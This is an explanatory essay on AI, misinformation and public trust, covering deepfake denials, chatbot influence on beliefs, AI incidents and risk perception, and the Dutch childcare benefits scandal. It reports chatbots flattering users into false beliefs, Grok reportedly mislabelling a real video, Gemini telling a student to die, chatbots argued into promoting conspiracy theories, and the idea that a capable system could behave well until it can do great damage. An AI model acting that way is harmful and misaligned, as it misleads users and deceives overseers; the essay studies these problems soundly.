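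The minister's denial by itself should do little to change viewers' minds, since he would probably deny the bribe whether or not he took it. It can still help him if it reminds viewers that fakes exist, or if it gives his supporters an excuse to stand by him.

### Do false claims of fakery work?

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested both routes in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented response that either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents for spreading a false story.

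Both responses worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw a false claim of misinformation. Even supporters of the other party became slightly less opposed to the politician.

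The claims mostly failed against video. Stressing uncertainty had no significant effect in either of the two experiments that used video. Blaming opponents had no significant effect in February 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. By then, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 to 8 percent. That may explain the change, but the later experiment also took place just after an election, when party loyalties were strong.

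It is less certain how much of this gain depends on deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues found that claims of misinformation worked better than an apology and at least as well as a plain denial. Some of the gain may therefore come from denial itself, which helped politicians long before AI. The claims also raised support without consistently reducing belief in the scandal. The clearest drop in belief came in the last experiment, where 44 percent of people who saw no response believed the politician had said the words, compared with 35 or 36 percent of those who saw a false claim of misinformation. In one experiment, a fact-check removed the politician's gain.

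A newer experiment, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), found a liar's dividend for video as well. The researchers showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a real clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words, and asked them to imagine seeing it on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a statement that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

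Most of that large difference probably isn't a liar's dividend. An apology confirms that the politician did something wrong, so comparing the deepfake claim with an apology probably overstates the claim's benefit. In the team's analysis, the belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the effect (0.20 of 1.22 points). The experiment still shows that a false claim can make people doubt real footage, because participants who read it rated the video as more likely to be manipulated. A larger study that compared the deepfake claim with silence and with a plain denial would show how much politicians gain from it.

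Evidence from real cases is mixed. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated, although investigations found it authentic. Mohamed examined 105 top comments on Ardol's post and found that 91.4 percent distrusted his claim and 1.9 percent accepted it. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet imitate the inside jokes and overlapping voices in the recording. That argument has weakened as the technology has improved. People who write popular comments also may not be typical of those who read them.

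People sometimes disbelieve true material even when nobody is trying to escape blame. In March 2026, rumours spread that an Iranian strike had killed Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) reports that many people dismissed a real video of him as AI-generated because his hand seemed to have six fingers, and that one post on the subject drew nearly five million views. Netanyahu then released a video of himself drinking coffee. According to IBTimes UK's *'Proof-Of-Life' Or Deepfake?*, the chatbot Grok reportedly labelled that video AI-generated too, while LatestLY says that Grok repeatedly debunked the death rumours. Both accounts may be true, since a chatbot can give different answers to different users. If Grok did label the video AI-generated, its error directly strengthened disbelief in a real video.

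The doubters had some reason for caution, because PolitiFact found signs of AI in another video that supposedly showed Netanyahu injured. But evidence did little to persuade the most committed doubters. An analyst told BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, that when users learned the six fingers were an illusion, they moved on to the next supposed flaw. Checking systems can also be wrong. In September 2026, X users wrote a note to correct a post, but the note called a genuine video of the actor Mel Gibson fake, as Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026) explains.

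In court, falsely claiming that evidence is fake can help the person who makes the claim even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), an analysis of evidence at the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who says that someone cloned his voice in a video of an unlawful order. His claim may delay the trial, force the prosecution to pay for experts and reduce the weight judges give to the recording. Surveys of public opinion would not detect any of these effects.

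### Do warnings lower trust in real news?

Neither Schiff and colleagues nor Grohmann and colleagues found that a single false claim of fakery lowered trust in the media generally. If it did, each scandal would make the next one easier to deny. In the German experiment, people who thought the real video was fake also trusted the media less, but that correlation may only mean that distrustful people are more likely to judge a video fake.

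General warnings about AI have clearer effects. *Echoes of Doubt* (2025) showed 897 Canadian adults short videos that explained how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. The videos made people more likely to call online news false but no better at telling false stories from genuine ones.

The harm from such a shift depends on what share of the stories people normally read are true. Suppose a feed has 90 true stories and 10 false ones, and a warning makes a reader 10 percentage points more likely to call any story false. She will catch one more false story and reject nine more true ones. A test with equal numbers of true and false stories doesn't show this harm, because the gains and losses cancel out.

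Better training can avoid the problem. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans. The lessons included lists of visual clues, demonstrations of those clues and practice with feedback. They improved people's ability to separate deepfake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points and did not reduce trust in the real images. The results probably differ because these lessons mostly taught people what to look for, while the Canadian videos mainly showed what AI could do. However, visual clues go out of date as image generators improve.

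Lower trust also doesn't always lead people to abandon good sources. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in early 2025. About 17,000 readers took one of two quizzes. Those asked to pick out AI-generated pictures got 28 percent of the answers right, while those asked where real photographs had been taken got 88 percent right.

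Readers who took the AI quiz became more worried about misinformation and trusted every news source slightly less, including the newspaper itself. The fall in trust was 0.05 standard deviations in the slides from July 2026 and 0.1 in the abstract by Campante and colleagues. Yet these readers visited the newspaper's site 2.5 percent more often over the next few days, and five months later their subscription cancellation rate was about a third lower than the other group's. Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which AI makes all sources less reliable but harms careful ones less, so a careful newspaper becomes more valuable by comparison.

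Nearly all the participants already subscribed to the paper, so the result may not apply to people without a source they trust. The effect on concern about misinformation also seems to fade, since a February 2026 survey of a different group found none.

### Handing judgement to a chatbot

People can also trust an AI system too much. The largest study of this in real conversations is by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a team from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and two outside research groups. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals a user's real values, so the team mainly measured the potential for such harm, in three categories:

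- Reality distortion: the chatbot could lead the user to a false belief, for example by confirming an imagined government plot.
- Value judgement distortion: the user leaves moral questions to the chatbot, such as whether she is a good person.
- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions, for instance by sending a partner messages that the chatbot has written word for word.

The team analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category. The larger model also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability.

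Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential in any category appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1 percent on software development. The most common cause of reality distortion was flattery. Users stated a belief, the chatbot confirmed it with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the users built on it. Outright invention by the chatbot was rare.

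These rates are rough. The larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but on a four-level scale, one level can separate a moderate case from a severe one. Small errors also matter more when the behaviour is rare. If the model wrongly flagged just 1 harmless conversation in 2,000, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the severe reality distortion figure. The data cover only one company's models from a year ago.

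The evidence on trends comes from a different dataset. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. Gomez and colleagues report this trend together with the rate from the 1.5 million conversations, as if both came from the same dataset. But people who rate conversations may differ from other users, and the mix of people who rate them may have changed. The rise began around the release of two new Claude models but was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any single cause.

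Users' ratings don't reliably reveal this kind of harm. Users gave above-average approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential for it, and to those in which they showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Their approval was below average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it. Users who have accepted a delusion think the chatbot was right, so they have no reason to object as they might to a bad message they had sent.

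The study offers little evidence of what users believed later. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048 percent of conversations that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as an announcement that he would confront a supposed conspirator. They think this is probably a lower bound, because people who act on bad advice may not return to tell the chatbot. Other users may have dropped the idea after talking to a friend. The transcripts cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot, since someone who thinks he is under surveillance can also find encouragement on an internet forum. To learn more, researchers would have to interview consenting users weeks later and compare them with similar people who did not use a chatbot.

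### Does one failure lower trust in other systems?

People often stop using an AI system after they see it make a mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a human.

Distrust can also spread to systems that had no part in the failure. In 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, Chiara Longoni and colleagues (2023) told people that either an algorithm or a person had made an error in a public service, such as the allocation of benefits. Participants were more likely to expect the same failure from another algorithm than from another person. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than people are.

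People who judge all AI systems by the failures of one are partly right, because research on correlated errors found that leading language models often make the same mistakes. But systems also differ. Someone who judged every chatbot in the EBU's news test by Gemini, the worst of the four, would have been too harsh on the others.

Suspicion also spreads when people can't tell what an AI has made. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites earlier research on the "Replicant Effect", in which readers who know that human and AI writing are mixed together penalise the writing they suspect is AI-generated. A human author may then lose readers because of other people's poor AI-written books.

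It is less clear whether distrust extends to the institution that uses a system. BBC research that accompanied the EBU study found that people blame news providers as well as AI developers for errors in AI summaries, even though the provider may have had no control over the summary. These were survey answers, and people may act differently, as the German newspaper's readers did. A stronger test would follow the users of several similar agencies before and after one of them had a public AI failure, and record both their trust and whether they kept using the service.

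### When AI improves beliefs

AI can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the best-known evidence in *Science* in 2024. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to argue against the theory, while others talked to it about an unrelated subject. Among those it argued with, belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of the chatbot's claims and found nearly all of them true.

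Later experiments supported the result and helped explain it. Costello and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when the chatbot could not use facts and evidence. In 2025, Esther Boissin and colleagues found that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect does not depend on special trust in AI.

Talking with a chatbot can also restore belief in true stories. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), one participant called a genuine story about elections in Kyrgyzstan fake, then became completely confident that it was real after a chatbot explained the country's politics. But such dialogues built "no lasting discernment skills", according to the paper's full title. People who become certain of something because a chatbot told them so will be wrong if the chatbot is wrong.

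The same persuasive ability can also mislead people. In experiments that Costello and colleagues reported in 2026, a chatbot told to argue for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it about as much as one arguing against it lowered belief. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested political persuasion by language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain in 2025 and found that methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

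Comparing these results with those of Sharma and colleagues isn't enough to show whether AI improves beliefs overall. Costello's team chose people with a false belief and told the chatbot to challenge it. In the worst of the Claude conversations, users were looking for agreement and got it. Nobody knows how many ordinary users have each kind of conversation.

To measure the net effect of chatbots on people's beliefs, researchers would need to randomly vary participants' access to chatbots over months, let them choose their own topics, and test their beliefs about both true and false claims. Even a large trial would miss the rarest harms. At the rate Sharma and colleagues measured, 2,000 conversations would include only one or two with severe reality distortion potential, so researchers would also need to follow heavy and vulnerable users separately. Weighing the results would also be difficult,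 because a small improvement in many people's beliefs about history is hard to compare with one person's conviction that his family is spying on him.

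## How incidents shape public judgement of AI risk

Few people have seen an AI system do serious harm, so the public's beliefs about the dangers of AI come mostly from news reports, officials and other people. These beliefs affect which products people use and which laws they support. An incident can make the beliefs more accurate or less accurate.

### From an event to a belief

Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed the "social amplification of risk" framework in 1988 to explain why the public sometimes reacts strongly to hazards that experts consider minor and ignores others that experts consider serious. In their account, news of a hazard passes through scientists, reporters, government agencies, campaign groups and friends, each of whom can strengthen the message, weaken it or change its meaning. The message tends to gain strength when there is a lot of news about the hazard, when experts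 disagree about it, or when the news is dramatic or worded in terms that have strong associations.

A fatal crash in Florida in 2016 illustrates the steps. The event was the death of a man whose Tesla failed to detect a truck crossing its path while in Autopilot, a driver-assistance mode. The next step was selection, as reporters around the world wrote about this crash because it was the first recorded death involving a self-driving car. About 100 people died on American roads each day that year, mostly without national coverage.

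After the fatal crash, Tesla said that its customers had driven 130 million miles on Autopilot before it, while Americans in general had one fatal accident every 94 million miles. The comparison was weak, because one death is too little data to estimate a rate and drivers used Autopilot mostly on easy roads, but it still gave people a reason to find the crash reassuring.

After an incident, people avoid the product, complain or demand an investigation. Jack Stilgoe analysed the language of public reports on the Tesla crash and called this process "haphazard social learning". Building on his study and others, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) add in *From Incidents to Insights* that such reactions help regulators decide who is liable and how safe is safe enough.

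Secondary effects can reach people far from the event. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the next year.

The selection step is very uneven for AI. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which had from 1 to 58 news reports each and averaged about five. The incidents that produced the greatest demand for new laws mostly involved deepfakes whose makers nobody could identify. There was little or no formal response to many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) argues that records drawn from news contain too many sudden, dramatic events and too few slow or widely spread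 harms. People who follow the news get a similarly skewed sample.

Critics of the framework, including the anthropologist Steve Rayner, objected that "amplification" implies a true level of risk that the public then distorts. That assumption is reasonable for train crashes, where good statistics exist, but much less so for advanced AI, because experts disagree widely about the danger. The framework helps explain how a reaction grew, but it can't settle whether the reaction was too large.

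### Small accidents as signals

Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that people partly judge an accident by what they infer from it about future ones. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come. Slovic called this the accident's signal potential. He found it was highest for hazards that people both dreaded and thought were poorly understood.

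His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Nobody died, and people living nearby received, on average, less radiation than from a chest X-ray. Yet the accident led to stricter and more expensive regulation, and it increased opposition to nuclear power in many countries. CBS News found that the share of Americans who approved of building more nuclear plants fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent just after the accident, although some of that fall may have come before the accident.

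A strong reaction to a small accident isn't necessarily irrational. Suppose people estimate how often a technology causes serious accidents, and their estimate carries as much weight as a record of *a* past accidents. In a standard statistical model for rare events (a gamma prior with Poisson counts), one more accident straight away multiplies the estimated rate by

(a + 1) / a

For railways, *a* might be 100, so another crash raises the estimate by 1 percent. For a new technology with an *a* of 1, a crash of the same size doubles it. How far the estimate should rise for related systems depends on what they have in common with the one that failed. A fault in one company's software should raise the estimate for its competitors' systems only a little, while a weakness in a training method that every company uses should raise it a lot.

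### Alarm, false reassurance and habituation

People can become too alarmed when a report shows that something can happen but not how often it does. Gemini's message telling a student to die was one reply among a vast number. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the number of recorded incidents depends on how likely people are to report them, how much people use AI, and how often that use causes harm. If use triples and reporters become twice as likely to cover a failure, the count rises sixfold even though each use is as safe as before.

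Near misses can make people underestimate risk. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people judged managers who had escaped disaster by luck almost as favourably as managers whose projects had simply succeeded. People who knew of earlier near misses also made riskier choices. They treated a good outcome as evidence of safety and gave too little weight to how close the project had come to failing.

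The Three Mile Island accident also followed a near miss. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, so it suffered no damage. Engineers at the company that designed both plants wrote warnings, but these did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake 18 months later.

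A series of harmless outcomes is weak evidence of safety. If a kind of failure has a 10 percent chance of becoming a disaster each time, the chance that nine in a row will pass without a disaster is 0.9 to the power of nine, or about 39 percent. Someone who had seen those nine failures could easily conclude that the tenth would be harmless too.

Habituation means that people react less to each new failure of a familiar kind. The invented citations in *Mata v. Avianca* made news around the world in 2023. Charlotin's database now holds more than two thousand such cases, and few of the later ones attracted much attention. Some of this loss of interest is reasonable, because by the formula above, the 101st accident changes a sensible person's estimate by only 1 percent.

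It is a mistake to treat a failure as acceptable because it is no longer surprising. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this mistake in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, and as each shuttle returned safely, they and their managers came to accept damage they had once considered a serious problem. To tell this mistake from a reasonable loss of interest, a pollster could ask people how often they think a failure happens and whether they find that rate acceptable, since news coverage can't show either.

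### Blaming AI for the November 2026 outages

People can also blame AI for events that it did not cause. In November 2026 a series of technology failures hit large American institutions within a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, describe the main ones:

- On 11 November Microsoft's email and office services failed worldwide. Microsoft traced the failure to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer.
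- On 13 November a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the country for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years.
- On 16 November a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and United Airlines held departing flights after a failure of its own.
- On 17 November an internal update disrupted Apple's App Store and other services, Marriott customers had trouble signing in, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost a network for classified messages.

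The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft added that its outage did not stem from AI. By then AI was already the "chief suspect", according to *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026). A blog post, *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop* (Greenwood, 2026), said that nobody would believe the claim in its title and blamed the technology industry for this.

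AI was indirectly connected to at least one failure. In October AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations hurried to install the patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the patching, including at the NSA. The agency said the network failed during scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts can be true if the maintenance included installing the patches.

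Some reports extend this explanation to most of the outages. Mathis cites a Washington Sun article in which experts said so, and International Business Times' *Cyber Experts Mostly Blame Interconnected Systems and AI 'Patching' For Outages* (2026) gives a similar account. Of the causes the institutions named, only the NSA's clearly supports it. Microsoft's failure also began with a fix, but the company did not say what the fix was for. JPMorgan Chase described a bug and Apple described an internal update, and neither mentioned a flaw found by AI.

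One could argue that the NSA outage was an AI incident, because the OECD's definition includes indirect harm. That would stretch the term, since fixes for flaws that people find also break systems. But AI can find flaws much faster than organisations can safely fix them, and a record that left out every such outage would miss the resulting harm.

How surprising it was to have seven failures in seven days depends on how often failures of this size normally happen. If they occur independently at an average of one a week, the chance of at least one calendar week with seven or more in a year is about 0.4 percent. At an average of two a week it is about 21 percent, and at three a week about 83 percent. Most of the people arguing over whether the outages were a coincidence probably did not know the normal rate. Once outages are news, reporters also cover failures they would have ignored a month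 earlier, such as sign-in trouble at a hotel chain, which makes a coincidence even harder to judge.

Polls show widespread suspicion, but of hackers more than of AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* found that 46 percent of 1,050 likely voters surveyed on 18, 19 and 22 November thought the problems were part of a coordinated cyberattack, while 28 percent thought they were a coincidence and 26 percent were unsure. These answers add up to 100 percent, so the poll had no separate answer for people who thought urgent patching connected some of the failures. Some of them may have chosen the cyberattack as the nearest alternative to coincidence, so the poll may overstate belief in an attack.

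The Economist/YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,623 US citizens from 20 to 23 November. According to YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026), 65 percent were at least somewhat worried about major cyberattacks, including 27 percent who were very worried. Without answers to the same question from early November, it is unclear how much of that worry the outages caused. The survey also asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, so its data could show whether people who thought the outages were related were also more worried about AI, but not which belief came first.

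Social media gave an inflated impression of how many people believed conspiracy theories about the outages. Research reported in *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) found that suspected bots of unknown origin produced nearly a third of the conspiratorial posts. The rest probably came from real people. Bots add to what Kasperson and colleagues call the volume of a message, and people who see a claim many times may assume that many others believe it.

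The suspicion had some effect on behaviour. The Kansas Press Association's opinion piece *Why conspiracy theories thrive during uncertainty* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that some Americans were stocking up on emergency supplies because they feared infrastructure would collapse. Mathis calls this a "panic-buying spree". Sales figures would show whether the buying was widespread.

### Opinion after the Coxon resignation

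An event can change how people judge AI even if no system has failed. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a series of posts that neither company was acting responsibly. Two days later Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen the posts. A blog post by paddo, *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), reported 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. One person can view a post several times, so the number of people who saw them was probably well below 169 million.

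Coxon's resignation had several of the features that strengthen a message: he had inside knowledge, he used dramatic language, and senior colleagues did not dismiss him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. For the public, their agreement is better evidence than the number of views, because both men know the systems well and had reasons to defend the company.

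Public opinion in polls changed much less than public attention. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll published two weeks after the resignation. In it, 39 percent of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March. Only 11 percent saw a positive impact.

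A three-point rise between two simple random samples of 1,000 people each is hard to distinguish from chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about four points. Each poll would need about 2,000 people for the rise to be statistically significant at the 95 percent level. Even a real rise could have come from other AI news in the same weeks.

Worry was also growing long before Coxon resigned. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 percent of Americans in a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. That share had risen 11 points since April 2025, or about one point a month. If opinion in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was moving at a similar pace, about a third of the September rise would have happened anyway.

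Opinion on the speed of AI development seems to have changed little. In July 2026 YouGov found that 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent said it was developing too fast. The pollsters used different samples and wording, which could hide a small change, but a large one is unlikely. The polls suggest that the resignation drew attention to a worry most people already had, although some commentators treated it as a turning point in public opinion.

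AAA, an American motoring organisation, surveyed about 1,000 adults in April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. It found that 73 percent were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, up from 63 percent in late 2017. This rise was much larger than the change in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, probably because people could easily connect the crash with one kind of product. But fear had fallen by 15 points during 2017, so large swings in this series also happened without a famous crash.

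Experiments can separate a message's effect from the effect of other news. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the larger concern. This is evidence that a warning like Coxon's doesn't distract the public from harms AI already causes. The experiments measured opinion just after people read the headlines, so they can't show how long the effect lasts.

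A better design for real incidents is to interview the same people before and after. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 Americans about AI in February and March 2026 and ran another round in June and July. If the same people answered a further round soon after a major incident, researchers could see which individuals changed their minds. The change between the first two rounds would help them estimate how opinion would have moved without the incident. People learn of a famous incident at almost the same time, so researchers would still need to compare those who followed the news closely with those who hardly noticed it.

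### The warning shot debate

In discussions of AI risk, a "warning shot" is a failure serious enough to convince people of a greater danger but limited enough for society to recover. Some people who fear a catastrophe hope for one because they think governments rarely impose costly rules against a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, harmful events that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. He found that they can push a neglected problem up the political agenda, especially when organised groups are ready to use them.

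Drug regulation is one of the best precedents. Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the drug. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to regulate the drug industry had been struggling in Congress until the scandal created the political will to pass a version of it in 1962. The law drew largely on the existing bill and required companies to prove that a drug worked, although thalidomide's problem had been its safety.

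Three Mile Island had more mixed results. Within a year, American utilities had founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, and regulators had demanded better training and control rooms. These changes addressed the causes of the accident. But regulators authorised no new reactor between 1978 and 2012, and utilities went on burning coal, whose air pollution kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. The accident was not the only reason. Utilities had already been cancelling reactors for several years because costs were rising and demand was growing more slowly than expected.

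Critics doubt that a warning shot from AI would be as useful as its supporters hope, partly because people could interpret it in different ways. After Three Mile Island, opponents of nuclear power pointed to the meltdown, while supporters pointed to the containment building that had kept most of the radiation inside. An AI failure may be harder to interpret, since the developer often holds most of the evidence, and people can blame the model, its user or the company that installed it. People disputed the causes of the November outages even though the institutions had explained several of them within days.

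Partisanship is a weaker objection at present. In YouGov's July poll, 68 percent of Democrats, 65 percent of independents and 56 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was not a polarised issue, although supporters of the two parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to protect the public interest. That difference could matter after a disaster, when people would have to decide whose explanation to believe. American opinion on Covid-19 divided along party lines within weeks, once politicians took opposing positions on what to do.

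A frightened government might also pass a broad law that does little about the cause, or give itself powers that it later keeps. Public support for action already exists. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 percent said it would be bad, while 73 percent put safe development ahead of keeping the country's lead. But legislators would still have to decide which systems to restrict and what safety tests to require.

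The deepest disagreement is over whether a limited disaster would come before a much larger one. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that perhaps nothing short of the real thing would convince everyone that the danger is close. Society may get several clear warnings if AI systems become dangerous gradually, but early failures may look minor or unrelated if a capable system behaves well until it can do great damage. A long series of small incidents could also get people used to AI failures before a more serious one occurs.

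The precedents suggest that preparation strongly affects what a warning achieves. Kefauver had a bill ready, while the engineers who understood the Davis-Besse failure had no reliable way to warn other plants. Legislators could draft AI rules before a disaster and decide what kinds of failure would bring them into force. Investigators would then spend less time arguing about whether an event was serious enough to act on, though they would still have to establish what caused it.

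## How failing systems shift power to those who run them

An organisation that runs an AI system usually knows much more about it than the people the system affects. When the system fails, this advantage can turn into power over them. A government agency may treat a wrong result as correct until the person affected proves otherwise. A company may change a system that millions of people use, and none of them can refuse the change or find out why it was made. The operator can also lose power if a court, a parliament or the public learns of a failure and reacts.

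### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and works out later what each family should have received. For years the tax authority, which runs the scheme, wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay everything. The main accounts are the House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

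In spring 2013, Dutch media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had collected housing and healthcare benefits using fake addresses. Ministers promised tougher checks, and that year the tax authority introduced a risk classification model trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The model gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who had no information about why they had scored high.

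The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was discriminatory. The government told Amnesty International that a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. That defence is weak, because applicants received higher scores for lacking Dutch citizenship.

Officials came to suspect many parents without using the model. A special team investigated childcare agencies, and the tax authority then stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used them. Officials assumed that 80 percent of these parents were in the wrong, but they had no data to support that figure. Staff also searched records by nationality. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

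A parent under investigation had to prove she was entitled to the money, and a missing signature could be enough for her to fail. Parents who asked what was wrong with their papers often got no answer. Officials could also decide a debt resulted from "malice or gross negligence", which barred the parent from a repayment plan based on what she could afford. They applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019.

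A later check of a sample found the label unjustified in 94 percent of cases. The authority could rarely back up its accusation, but the figure doesn't show that 94 percent of the parents were innocent, because it includes cases in which officials had failed to record a proper reason or tell the parent what it was. Amnesty International says that officials applied the label by default to anyone who owed more than €3,000. The inquiry had a 2016 memo proposing this as a quick way to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans, but did not know what happened to the proposal.

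The debts were large because the authority reclaimed a whole year's allowance for any error, a practice called "all or nothing". At the highest rate, for example, a poor family with childcare costs of €10,000 a year would receive €9,600 from the state and pay €400 itself. If the family paid only €300, a proportionate rule would still give it 96 percent of the €9,900 actually spent, so it would owe the state €96. Under "all or nothing" it would owe the full €9,600. With the malice label, it would have to repay this in 24 monthly instalments of €400, and it could lose its car or home if it fell behind. A rich family with the same costs would owe €3,330, because it had received less.

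The tax authority also had a financial motive. It received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by cutting benefits it considered wrongly paid.

Appeals seldom helped. Officials dealt with objections slowly, and reviewers were not independent of the people whose decisions they reviewed. The authority had taken its strict reading of the law to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, which accepted it for years without asking whether the penalty was proportionate. Officials then told ministers that these rulings left no legal way to be more lenient.

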